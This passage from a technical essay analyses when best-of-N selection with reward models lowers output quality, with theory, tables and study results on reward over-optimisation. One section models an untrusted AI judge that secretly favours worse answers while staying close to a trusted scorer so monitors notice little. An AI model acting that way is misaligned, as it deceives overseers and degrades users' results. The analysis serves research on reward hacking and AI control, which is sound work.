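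The error in this example is bounded, so strictly speaking its distribution isn't heavy-tailed. The same holds for errors on the output of any real language model, because the model can produce only finitely many texts up to a given maximum length. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat a distribution as heavy-tailed in practice if it contains sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well over its actual range.

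#### A small KL divergence gives no protection

When developers train a model to increase its proxy reward, they often penalise its KL divergence from the original model. Kwa and colleagues showed that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a model can raise its average proxy reward by any amount while keeping the KL divergence arbitrarily small.

Training can raise the average score by making a few extreme outputs slightly less rare. Suppose one output in 100,000 scores about 1,000 points. If training raises its frequency to one in 1,000, the average score rises by about a point. The KL divergence is below 0.005 nats, compared with a bound of 1.84 nats for best-of-16. The other 99.9% of outputs are as good or bad as before, so average quality hardly changes. This can't happen if the reward is light-tailed, because a limit on the KL divergence then also limits how far the average score can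 rise.

Best-of-N is more limited in this respect because it can make an output at most N times as probable. The result still matters to anyone who uses the KL divergence to judge whether selection is safe. Even when a small divergence shows that most outputs are unchanged, a higher average score may not reflect better outputs.

#### Are the errors of real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 short texts at temperature 1, each starting from five random tokens, and scored them with Starling. The scores were roughly normally distributed, with no sign of a heavy tail. The OpenAssistant model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were also close to normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous,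 because one outlier could indicate a heavy tail.

Random sampling rarely reaches the most extreme scores, so the researchers also used a search algorithm that repeatedly replaces tokens in a text to raise Starling's score. The best text it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's ordinary output. Llama's log-probability for that text was about −1,340. A version of Llama that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original, but its average score would be only about 0.02 higher. The text is irrelevant to best-of-N because no feasible number of samples would include it.

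This is fairly good evidence that the two scorers have light tails over the relevant range, since 16,000 samples cover far more of the ranking than best-of-64 reaches. But Kwa and colleagues measured the distribution of scores, not of errors. They infer that the errors are light-tailed because heavy-tailed quality and heavy-tailed error would rarely add up to a light-tailed score. Texts that start from random tokens also differ from answers to real questions. A buggy test suite or simulator might have quite different tails from a reward model's.

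### Errors that favour bad outputs

When the error has light tails, selection is guaranteed to help only if the error is also independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues say this independence seems not to hold in practice. For example, a reward model trained on human judgements may have learned that confident, detailed answers are usually better. It will then overrate answers that are confident, detailed and wrong, while a correct answer has less room to be overrated.

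The highest-scored sample can be bad even if the scorer's errors average zero at every level of quality. Suppose true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The scorer is exact except on outputs between one and two standard deviations below average (about 14% of the total), where its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. It underrates these outputs as often as it overrates them, and neither the quality nor the errors have heavy tails.

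An output that the scorer judges accurately can score above 4 only if its quality is more than four standard deviations above average, which happens about three times in 100,000. A poor output needs only a lucky error, and far more outputs reach that score this way. About one output in 1,800 scores above 4, and the average quality of these outputs is almost one standard deviation below that of a random sample. With a large enough N, best-of-N therefore returns something clearly worse than a random choice would. This happens because the scores of bad outputs are less reliable, so picking the highest score tends to select a bad output that was overrated, even though the scorer doesn't generally score bad outputs higher.

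#### The 1% example with wrong answers

The effect is stronger if the overrated outputs are all wrong. Suppose the same scorer still picks a right answer 90% of the time in ordinary pools of four or more, but the 1% of samples that outscore everything else are always wrong. Any pool that contains one of them gives a wrong answer, so accuracy with N samples is 0.9 × 0.99ᴺ.

| N | Pools with no overrated sample | Accuracy if the overrated 1% are typical samples | Accuracy if the overrated 1% are always wrong |
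|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.1% | 89.3% | 86.5% |
| 8 | 92.3% | 88.6% | 83.0% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 87.3% | 76.6% |
| 23 | 79.4% | 86.3% | 71.4% |
| 64 | 52.6% | 81.5% | 47.3% |
| 256 | 7.6% | 73.4% | 6.9% |

In the last column, best-of-N accuracy falls below the greedy output's 83.5% at N = 8, but it doesn't fall below a random sample's 72% until N = 23. Between those two points, anyone who compares best-of-N only with a random sample will miss that it is worse than greedy decoding. At N = 256, nearly every pool contains a right answer, but the scorer picks a wrong answer 93% of the time.

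An ordinary test of the scorer would hardly reveal the problem. Developers often test a scorer by giving it one right and one wrong answer and checking whether it scores the right one higher. Wrong answers make up 28% of this model's samples and overrated wrong answers make up 1%, so the flaw affects only one in 28 of these comparisons, or 3.6%. Yet it decides the result in 47% of pools at N = 64. A scorer with slightly lower accuracy on pairs but no such flaw would be a much better choice for large N.

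#### Variants of Goodhart's law

Regressional Goodhart is one of several ways a measure can fail when it is used as a target. The measure is the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high value also selects for noise. This is the winner's curse. It occurs in both the bell-curve and heavy-tailed cases, which differ in how much quality comes with the noise.

In extremal Goodhart, the measure tracks the goal over its usual range but not at extreme values. The 1% of wrong answers that outscore everything else are an example. Of the variants discussed here, only this one can make the highest-scored sample worse than a random one.

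In two further variants, someone or something changes the outputs to raise the score. In causal Goodhart, the change affects the measure but not the goal, as when a writer adds length because good answers tend to be long. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with a different goal exploits the measure on purpose. Best-of-N only chooses among existing outputs, so it does neither by itself. But if developers have trained the model against the same scorer, many more of its samples may be overrated.

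### How much can an average error guarantee?

The examples so far assume a particular pattern of errors, which a developer seldom knows. Huang and colleagues asked what can be guaranteed for a single prompt from just two numbers, one describing the scorer and the other the model.

The first is the reward error,

ε² = E[(proxy reward − true quality)²],

averaged over the model's ordinary outputs for that prompt. Its square root, ε, is the typical size of the scorer's mistakes. Developers can reduce it by training the scorer on outputs from the same model. Because it is an average over ordinary outputs, a large mistake on a rare output adds little to it.

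The second number is coverage. Imagine an ideal distribution π* over answers that one would like to match, such as a random choice among the right ones. Coverage measures how concentrated this ideal is compared with the model's own distribution π:

C = E[π*(y | x) / π(y | x)],

where the average is over answers y from the ideal distribution. If 5% of the model's samples are right, and the ideal picks among the right ones in proportion to their original probabilities, each becomes 20 times as probable as before, so C = 20. A low value means good coverage, because the model already writes the desired answers often.

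The ideal could also be the greedy output itself. Coverage would then be one divided by the probability that a random sample reproduces that exact text. For a long answer, this coverage is enormous. Defining the ideal as the set of all answers at least as good as the greedy one usually gives much lower coverage and a more useful comparison.

#### A limit on every selection rule

Huang and colleagues proved that no rule for choosing among samples can avoid losses caused by a poor scorer. For any rule and any coverage value C of at least 16 that the model allows, there is a problem in which the expected true quality of the chosen output falls short of the ideal by at least

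¼ × √(C × ε²).

With C = 16 and a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall is at least 0.1. Drawing more samples can't remove it, because the limit comes from the scorer's inaccuracy and holds for any N.

The square root arises because the ideal concentrates on answers that are rare among ordinary samples. A scorer with a small average error may still make large mistakes on those answers, and C determines how large they can be. This is a worst-case result, which shows that the rule fails on some problem with this average error and this C. A real scorer with the same average error may do much better.

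#### Why best-of-N has an upper limit on useful samples

For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues proved an upper bound on the shortfall. When true quality runs from 0 to 1, and leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, it is

shortfall ≲ C/N + √(N × ε²).

The bound applies once N is somewhat larger than C. Its first term falls as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer as good as the ideal. The second term, which covers the risk of picking an overrated answer, grows with N.

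The second term follows from the fact that best-of-N selection can't make any answer more than N times as probable. If the scorer's mistakes all fall on answers whose probability rises by that full factor of N, the average mistake on the winner can be up to √N times the typical mistake on an ordinary sample. With 100 samples and a typical mistake of 0.01, the winner could be overrated by 0.1 on average.

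The next table shows the formula worked out for C = 10 and ε = 0.01, with the omitted factors set to one. Only the pattern is meaningful, not the exact values.

| N | Risk of missing a good answer | Risk from overrated answers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 160 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

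The guarantee is best near N = 160. By N = 10,000 it is worthless, because the bound on the shortfall is at least 1, the largest shortfall possible. The best N grows roughly in proportion to (C/ε)^(2/3), so it is larger when the scorer is more accurate or the model rarely writes good answers.

The upper bound on the loss can rise without quality falling. If errors are moderate and unrelated to quality, for example, selection keeps improving the output even after a guarantee based on average error has become useless. Huang and colleagues therefore also proved lower bounds. For a given N and reward error, they constructed problems with good coverage in which the shortfall does grow in proportion to √(N × ε²), up to logarithmic factors. The 1% example shows a similar effect on a smaller scale. If the overrated answers score close to 1 but have a true quality of 0, they add 0.01 to the squared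 error. The second term then allows a loss of at least 80 points at N = 64, while the overrated answers actually spoil 47% of pools.

Even the best N may leave a larger shortfall than necessary. For every N, Huang and colleagues found a problem where the shortfall of best-of-N is at least on the order of ε^(2/3), while the limit that applies to all rules is on the order of ε. For a typical error of 0.001, and again ignoring constants, that is 0.01 compared with 0.001. N is the only setting in best-of-N, so raising it to find better candidates also makes the selection rely more on the score. Huang and colleagues propose a pessimistic algorithm that separates these two effects.

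#### When best-of-N is nearly as good as any rule

The bound is better when no single answer is much more probable under the ideal than under the model. Let C∞ be the largest ratio of an answer's probability under the ideal to its probability under the model, whereas C is the average ratio. The first term of the bound then shrinks exponentially, as exp(−N/C∞), and the best choice of N brings the shortfall close to the limit that applies to all rules.

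Questions with right and wrong answers fit this description. If the ideal picks among right answers in proportion to their original probabilities, every right answer has the same ratio, so C∞ and C are equal. If 5% of samples are right, both are 20. The factor exp(−N/20) is then 5% at N = 60, close to the 4.6% chance that none of 60 samples is right. For such questions, a developer who knew the best N would lose little by using best-of-N instead of a more elaborate rule. However, Huang and colleagues note that it may be impossible to know where over-optimisation starts, especially for each prompt separately. They also expect C∞ to be much larger than C in general, which would make this guarantee weak for many other tasks.

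#### How far below the simpler baselines?

These theorems compare best-of-N with an ideal, but the same reasoning limits how far best-of-N can fall below a random sample. The winner's proxy reward is, on average, at least as high as a random sample's. On average, the proxy reward overstates the winner's true quality by at most √N × ε and understates a random sample's by at most ε. The winner's expected true quality is therefore at most (√N + 1) × ε below that of a random sample.

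For ε = 0.01 and N = 16, the largest possible loss is 0.05, or five points on a scale of 0 to 100. If greedy decoding is three points better than a random sample on that prompt, best-of-16 can be at most eight points worse than greedy decoding. A developer who knew ε for each prompt could use this limit to choose an N for which the largest possible loss is acceptable.

Measuring ε is difficult because it requires knowing the true quality of many outputs for the same prompt, and the rare mistakes that matter most are easy to miss. If 1% of samples are badly overrated, a set of 100 labelled samples has a 37% chance of containing none of them.

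### Does quality have only one peak?

Khalaf and colleagues claim that expected true quality has at most one turning point as N grows. Their theorem covers any selection rule that becomes more likely to return high-scored outputs as its setting increases, which includes best-of-N. (They call such rules "greedy", in a sense unrelated to greedy decoding.) If true quality rises with N to a peak and then falls for good, a developer can find the best N by trying larger values until quality drops.

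The argument replaces each proxy reward by its rank u, the share of the model's outputs that score lower. A typical output has u = 0.5, and one in the top 1% has u above 0.99. Let r(u) be the average true quality of outputs at rank u. Under best-of-N, the winner's rank has the density N × uᴺ⁻¹, so expected true quality is

f(N) = ∫₀¹ r(u) × N × uᴺ⁻¹ du.

As N increases, the weight moves towards u = 1. At N = 100, the winner usually comes from the top few per cent of outputs, and with unlimited samples only r(1), the quality at the top of the ranking, matters. If the errors are moderate and unrelated to quality, r(u) rises all the way to the top. If they are independent but heavy-tailed, r(u) rises and then returns to the average. If the overrated outputs are all bad, r(u) ends below the average.

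Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four regimes according to the slope of r(u) at the two ends of the ranking.

| Regime | Slope at the bottom | Slope at the top | What happens as selection gets stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Zero or rising | Zero or rising | Quality never falls |
| Reward hacking | Rising | Falling | Quality rises, then falls |
| "Reward grokking" | Falling | Rising | Quality falls, then rises |
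| Immediate decline | Zero or falling | Zero or falling | Quality never rises |

If quality falls with rank at the top, f(N) must eventually fall as N grows. The slope at the bottom matters little in practice for best-of-N, because even N = 1 gives every rank equal weight, and the lowest ranks would dominate only if N could be smaller than one. For example, quality might rise steadily across the lowest 10% of ranks and then fall steadily back to its starting level at the top. This case counts as reward hacking in the table, but a developer would see quality decline from the second sample onwards.

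#### A counterexample with three turning points

The theorem is false as stated. It requires only that true quality be bounded and not zero everywhere, and Khalaf and colleagues repeat the claim in their conference slides without adding a condition on true quality.

Suppose an output is right if the scorer places it between the top 50% and the top 10%, or between the top 1% and the top 0.01%. All other outputs are wrong. The chance that none of N samples comes from the top share q of outputs is (1 − q)ᴺ, so the accuracy of best-of-N is

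f(N) = 0.9ᴺ − 0.5ᴺ + 0.9999ᴺ − 0.99ᴺ.

| N | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 0.30 |
| 300 | 0.92 |
| 30,000 | 0.05 |

As N grows, accuracy rises, falls, rises again and falls again. At N = 3, the selected sample usually comes from the first band of right answers. At N = 30, it often comes from the wrong answers between the two bands, and at N = 300 it usually comes from the second band. At N = 30,000, it is nearly always one of the wrong answers with the highest scores. Smoothing the edges of the bands would not change this pattern.

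The published proof relies on a theorem by Samuel Karlin, which limits how often a weighted average of a fixed function can change sign as the weights shift. Khalaf and colleagues apply it to a function that changes with N, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

#### The missing condition

The claim becomes true if r(u) itself has at most one turning point, so that true quality rises and then falls along the scorer's ranking, falls and then rises, or moves in only one direction. This follows from the rate at which expected quality changes with N:

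f′(N) = ∫₀¹ r′(u) × uᴺ × (−ln u) du,

where r′(u) is the slope of true quality at rank u. The factor multiplying the slope is never negative, and its weight moves towards higher ranks as N grows. Here the function r′(u) is fixed, so Karlin's theorem does apply. It implies that f(N) can't have more turning points than r(u). In the counterexample, r(u) has three turning points, and so does f(N).

It is plausible to assume one turning point if the scorer is generally reliable but overrates one kind of bad answer. The assumption is less plausible if several kinds of overrated answers rank at different levels. For example, programs that handle only the common inputs might score fairly high on a flawed test suite, correct programs higher, and programs that exploit a bug in the tests highest.

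HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' method for choosing the setting, assumes that there is a single peak. In the counterexample, a developer who stopped at the first drop would choose N = 3 and get an accuracy of 0.63, when about 460 samples would give nearly 0.95. A developer who tried only N = 30 and N = 300 would conclude that more samples help and might go on to choose a value at which almost every answer is wrong.

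A benchmark's average accuracy can also have several peaks when accuracy on each prompt has only one. If a benchmark has two prompts, and the right answers to the first lie between the top 50% and the top 10% of the ranking, accuracy on that prompt peaks at N = 3. If the right answers to the second lie between the top 1% and the top 0.01%, accuracy on it peaks near N = 460. The average accuracy is then exactly half the values in the table above, with the same three turning points. No single N suits both prompts, because accuracy on the second is only 3% at N = 3 and accuracy on the first is practically zero at N = 460.

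## How much quality is lost with learned reward models?

How much quality is lost depends mainly on the reward model. With a weak one, the selected answers can be worse on average than random samples, while with a strong one they can still be much better than random samples even when N is in the thousands. Most measurements compare the selected answer with a random sample or with the best result at any N, so comparing it with greedy output usually takes some extra arithmetic.

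### A reward model in place of human judges

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes with N, using a large reward model's scores in place of human judgements. Their best-of-N experiment had four steps.

1. A 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 wrote answers to a broad range of instructions.
2. A 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model scored pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the researchers labelled the higher-scored answer as the better one. This gave them 100,000 comparisons.
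3. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.
4. They ran best-of-N with each proxy and recorded the gold score of the selected answer.

Gao and colleagues scaled the gold scores so that the language model's answers average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The baseline is therefore the average score of a random sample. They did not score the greedy output.

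As N grew, the gold score of the selected answer rose and then fell, while its proxy reward kept rising. Larger proxies led to higher gold scores and a smaller decline. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance at predicting which answer the gold model preferred. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not improve the gold score, while training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

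A 6-billion-parameter language model started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter model and gained less from selection. But the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the proxy overstated the quality of the selected answers by almost the same amount. A stronger model therefore has less to gain from a given reward model but is no safer from over-optimisation. If its greedy output is better than its random samples by as much as a weaker model's is, selection is also less likely to close that gap.

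The gold model substitutes for people, but it has the same GPT-3 architecture as the proxies, so they may make some of the same mistakes. Shared mistakes count as correct, so the measured loss may be smaller than the loss human readers would notice. Gao and colleagues mention such correlations between reward models as one reason their results might not transfer to real settings.

### How many samples does it take to lose the gain?

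Gao and colleagues found that one formula fits the gold score of best-of-N for all their proxies:

R(d) = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(KL divergence).

R is the gain over a random sample. The constant α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β how strongly the curve bends downwards. Both change smoothly with the size of the proxy. The researchers chose the formula after seeing data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results of a new experiment well up to N = 60,000, where the KL divergence is about 10 nats.

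The formula implies that selection loses all its gain when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. R peaks at d = α/(2β), where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. It returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice as far, and the KL divergence is d squared.

Quadrupling the KL divergence takes far more than four times as many samples, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. If quality peaks at N = 64, the divergence at the peak is 3.17 nats, and best-of-N reaches four times that, 12.7 nats, at about N = 890,000. The next table gives the same calculation for other peaks.

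| Peak N | Half of the peak gain lost | All of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 34 |
| 8 | 90 | 340 |
| 16 | 570 | 4,200 |
| 64 | 28,000 | 890,000 |

With a scorer that peaks at N = 64, going from 64 samples to 512 would therefore lose only 8% of the peak gain. Drawing too many samples does much more harm with a scorer that peaks at N = 4, since best-of-34 is then no better than a random sample.

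The middle column can also be used to compare best-of-N with greedy decoding. Suppose best-of-N peaks at N = 64 and the greedy output is better than a random sample by half of the peak gain. Best-of-N then first overtakes greedy decoding at N = 3 and falls below it at about N = 28,000, when it has lost half of the peak gain. Selection is therefore the better choice over a very wide range of N.

That range shrinks quickly as greedy decoding's lead grows. If the lead is 75% of the peak gain, best-of-N beats greedy decoding from N = 5 to about N = 3,400. If the lead is 90%, the range is from 11 to about 660. If the lead is larger than the peak gain, best-of-N loses at every N. On this curve, if best-of-N loses at an ordinary N such as 16, it is more likely because the reward model adds too little than because N is far too large.

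The larger numbers in the table are extrapolations. Gao and colleagues stopped at 60,000 samples, so they could have seen a complete rise and fall only for a scorer that peaks at about N = 32 or earlier. The formula also can't hold for every N, because it predicts that quality falls without limit, and no answer from a real model has an infinitely bad score.

### What happens on a single prompt

The smooth curve is an average over many prompts. Gao and colleagues also list the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy selected for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

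| N | Selected answer | Proxy reward | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling text about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

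The usual answer is "a sponge", which best-of-10 selects. With 30 samples the proxy selects a vague and wrong answer, and with 100 it selects "a tornado". On the gold scale, best-of-1,000 scores 0.19 higher than the random sample in the first row but 0.82 lower than best-of-10. If greedy decoding had produced "a sponge", most people would judge every selected answer from N = 30 onwards to be worse than the greedy output.

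The gold model scores the pothole higher than the sponge, though most people would prefer the sponge. The highest gold score on this prompt is at N = 30,000, where the selected answer is wrong. The gold score also rises, falls and rises again, but this is only one sequence of growing pools, so we can't tell from it whether the expected quality for this prompt has more than one peak.

### Losses within 512 samples

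Questions with known answers can be scored without a gold model, and on these, quality can drop much sooner as N grows. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. They used a reward model from the OpenAssistant project to select one answer, and counted it as good only if its final result was correct. The table compares the accuracy of best-of-512 with the highest accuracy at any N.

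| Benchmark | Accuracy at the peak | Accuracy at N = 512 | Loss in points | Share of peak accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 7.7 | 10% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 3.0 | 26% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 15.6 | 90% |

The peak is a demanding baseline. It is the highest of several measured averages, so it is probably slightly too high by chance. A developer without labelled answers also can't know where it occurs. Still, the losses are much larger than the uncertainty Yu and colleagues report, which is at most 1.2 points for any figure in the table.

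#### Best-of-512 against a random sample

The table does not give the accuracy of a random sample, but other results from the same experiments narrow it down for GSM8K. When N = 1, every scorer has only one answer to choose from and so returns a random sample. Apart from noise, each scorer's peak accuracy is therefore at least that of a random sample. The weakest scorer Yu and colleagues tested, a randomly initialised network, peaked at 77.0%, so the average random sample was right at most about 77% of the time. The vertical axis of their GSM8K plot is marked every 2.5 points from 70% upwards, which suggests that no plotted accuracy is below about 68%.

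Selection at the best N therefore gained between 2 and 11 points over a random sample. The later loss of 7.7 points cancelled at least two thirds of that gain, and possibly all of it. On Gao and colleagues' curve, losing that share of the gain by N = 512 would require a peak at about N = 12 or earlier.

This range also gives a rough idea of how greedy decoding would have done. Best-of-512 scored 71.5%, which was between 5.5 points below a random sample and 3.5 points above it. All seven models that Song and colleagues tested answered more GSM8K questions correctly with greedy decoding than with random samples at temperature 1. If Llama-3.2-3B behaves the same way, its greedy output probably beat best-of-512, although not necessarily best-of-N at its peak.

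#### How the reward model goes wrong

In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first among 1,000 samples. In the question, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The correct difference between Raymond's and David's amounts is 100 pounds. The top-ranked answer reasons in numbered steps, but it takes half of David's amount instead of half of Sarah's and arrives at 50. On another question, the reward model ranked a short, correct answer 976th out of 1,000.

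The wrong answer scored 0.15, which was the best in the pool for its prompt, while the correct answer to the other prompt scored 0.31, which was close to the bottom. Because the scale shifts from prompt to prompt, a fixed minimum score would be a poor test of whether an answer is good.

The laundry answer also broke the prompt's rule for presenting the final number. Failures of this kind may explain part of the collapse on BIG-Bench Hard. Many of its tasks have only a few possible answers, so guessing would be right far more than 1.7% of the time. A score that low suggests that many selected answers gave no usable result in the expected form, whatever the quality of their reasoning. A misformatted answer is as bad as a wrong one for a program that needs to read the result, but it may be less of a problem for a person reading the text.

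#### How many questions must have been lost?

BIG-Bench Hard accuracy fell by 15.6 points between the peak and N = 512, so at least 15.6% of questions went from right to wrong. The share is higher if other questions went from wrong to right.

The averages in these studies don't show how often the selected answer is worse than the greedy output, because that requires comparing the two on each question.

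### Losses below a random sample

Huang and colleagues compared the selected answers with a random sample, a comparison missing from Yu and colleagues' table. They generated about 20,000 answers to each question at temperature 1 and repeatedly drew pools of up to 8,192 from them. With the OpenAssistant reward model, accuracy on GSM8K at first rose above that of a random sample, then declined as the pools grew. The table shows their GSM8K results for four reward models at N = 8,192. The changes in accuracy appear to be relative, so +10% would mean a rise from, for example, 70% to 77%.

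| Model that wrote the answers | OpenAssistant (1.4 billion parameters) | Gemma-based (2 billion) | Llama-based (3 billion) | ArmoRM (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +1.2% | +5.7% | +5.9% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +22.5% | +58.3% | +63.7% |

With the OpenAssistant reward model, all three language models did worse than if they had answered only once. The standard errors are between one and two percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the drops, especially for Mistral-7B. The results on harder benchmarks are less clear. On MATH, Phi-3-Mini was 3.3% above a random sample and Phi-3-Small was 4.9% below, with standard errors of 3.5 to 4 points.

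Mistral-7B is probably the clearest case in which best-of-N loses to greedy decoding. Song and colleagues found that greedy decoding beats a random sample on GSM8K for seven models, including Mistral-7B, again at temperature 1. If the two studies used similar model versions and prompts, best-of-8,192 with the OpenAssistant scorer was worse than a random sample, which was worse than the greedy output.

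Errors unrelated to quality can't push the average quality of the selected answers below that of a random sample, so these results imply that the reward model overrates answers that are worse than average. This fits Kwa and colleagues' finding that an OpenAssistant reward model's scores for random tokens were close to a bell curve.

The loss may have been gradual. At N = 8,192 the KL divergence is about 8 nats. According to Gao and colleagues' curve, if a scorer's gain has disappeared by then, the gain must have peaked at about N = 19 or earlier. Few products would draw 8,192 answers to a question, but 19 is well within the range developers use.

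### Strong reward models that keep their gains

The other columns of the table are evidence that over-optimisation is not inevitable at practical values of N. With the Llama-based reward model and ArmoRM, best-of-8,192 was still better than a random sample for all three language models, and Mistral-7B gave over 50% more correct answers. On MATH, the Llama-based reward model raised Phi-3-Mini's accuracy by 41.7% and Phi-3-Small's by 20.0%. In some combinations, accuracy rose with N and did not decline within the tested range. Huang and colleagues suggest that the answers in those cases were more like the reward model's training data.

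Even when best-of-N shows a gain at the largest N, the gain may have been higher at a smaller N. For Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, for example, Huang and colleagues' cautious selection rule reached +5.6% with the Gemma-based scorer, while best-of-8,192 reached +4.1%. With ArmoRM, best-of-8,192 did slightly better, at +13.1% compared with +12.4% for the cautious rule. On these benchmarks, when the scorer is good, plain best-of-N loses little quality that a more careful rule could recover.

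Whether these gains are enough to beat greedy decoding depends on the language model. Greedy decoding is very unlikely to match the 63.7% gain for Mistral-7B, but even a small advantage over the average sample would cancel the 1.2% gain for Phi-3-Small with the Gemma-based scorer. In Song and colleagues' data, Qwen2-7B's greedy output on GSM8K was 16% better than its average sample in relative terms. If greedy decoding had the same advantage for Phi-3-Mini, the 13.1% gain from ArmoRM would not be enough to match it.

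For all three models, the answers the Gemma-based scorer selects on GSM8K are better than a random sample, but at temperature 1 they may still be worse than the greedy answer.

### A scorer that favours worse answers on purpose

The reward models' errors in these experiments are accidental. A developer who uses an untrusted language model as the judge also has to consider that it might deliberately prefer worse answers. If it always picked terrible ones, the developer could easily catch it with a weaker but trusted scorer. It could do more damage by mostly agreeing with the trusted scorer and disagreeing only when the choice is close.

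This can be written as a simple formula. Let W be the trusted scorer's rating of an answer and V the answer's true quality. The misleading scorer ranks answers by

(1 − ε) × W − ε × V,

where ε sets how strongly it favours bad answers. With ε = 0 it copies the trusted scorer. The table shows the average winner for N = 16 if W and V both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. These values are invented.

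| ε | Trusted rating of the winner | True quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 1.71 | 0.49 |
| 0.33 | 1.53 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | 1.33 | −0.33 |

At ε = 0.2 the trusted rating has fallen by only 3%, but 45% of the gain in quality is gone. The trusted rating is at its maximum when ε = 0, so a small ε lowers it only slightly, by an amount that grows with the square of ε. True quality is not at a maximum there, so it falls in direct proportion to ε.

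Suppose the greedy output is 0.50 standard deviations better than a random sample. Selection with the trusted scorer does better, at 0.88. With ε = 0.2, selection does slightly worse than greedy decoding, but someone who monitors only the trusted ratings would see almost no change.

Reducing N does not help in this example. A smaller pool scales down both columns by the same factor, so any positive gain shrinks. When ε is above one third, quality declines from the second sample onwards. This differs from ordinary over-optimisation, where quality first rises to a peak and drawing fewer samples can recover the quality lost after it.

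### Does a reward model's accuracy predict the loss?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark of answer pairs. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well this accuracy predicts the result of selection. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations.

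For each combination they computed

The fraction of the gold model's improvement that the proxy achieves is (gold score with the proxy − gold score of the initial model) / (gold score with the gold model − gold score of the initial model).

The first term of the numerator is the average gold score when the proxy selects the output, and the first term of the denominator is the average when the gold model selects it. The ratio is therefore the fraction of the possible gain that the proxy achieves. The gain is measured from the initial model without selection, not from greedy decoding. A ratio of 1 means the proxy selects as well as the gold model, 0 means selection gives no gain, and a negative value means selection lowers the average gold score.

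Accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark for reward models, had a correlation with this share of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for reinforcement learning, which trains the language model to raise the proxy reward. Accuracy is therefore a useful guide to best-of-N, but it accounts for only 56% of the variation. Wen and colleagues found that reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. Real reward models also differ in size, architecture and training data, so their accuracy may predict less than it does for ten versions of one model.

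How closely the benchmark's prompts match the task also matters. For best-of-N on mathematics, the share of the gain achieved had a rank correlation of 0.61 with a reward model's accuracy on mathematical pairs, but only 0.24 to 0.34 with its accuracy on chat, code or safety pairs. For best-of-N on code, accuracy on code pairs had the highest correlation, at 0.72. An overall benchmark score averages these categories, so it can hide a weakness in the one a developer needs.

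Huang and colleagues' results also depended on the task. ArmoRM was slightly better than the Llama-based scorer on GSM8K, but on MATH it raised Phi-3-Mini's accuracy by 21.7%, only about half as much as the Llama-based scorer did. Newer reward models are not necessarily better. Yu and colleagues found that the OpenAssistant model from 2023 did better on GSM8K than two models of comparable size from 2025, although accuracy declined at large N with all three.

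Gao and colleagues had suspected that reward models with the same test loss, a finer measure than accuracy, would be equally robust to selection, and their data weakly supported this. The disagreement with Wen and colleagues may come from how each team produced its reward models. Gao and colleagues varied model size and the amount of data but kept the labels consistent, while Wen and colleagues corrupted the labels to different degrees.

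Rare, overrated answers also have little effect on pairwise accuracy, as the earlier example with 1% of such answers showed. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicts the outcome better when the benchmark has more answers per prompt, even if the total number of answers or the cost of labelling stays the same. A rare, overrated answer is more likely to appear in a larger pool and be ranked first, as it would in use.

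## Does it also happen with tests, simulators and robot verifiers?

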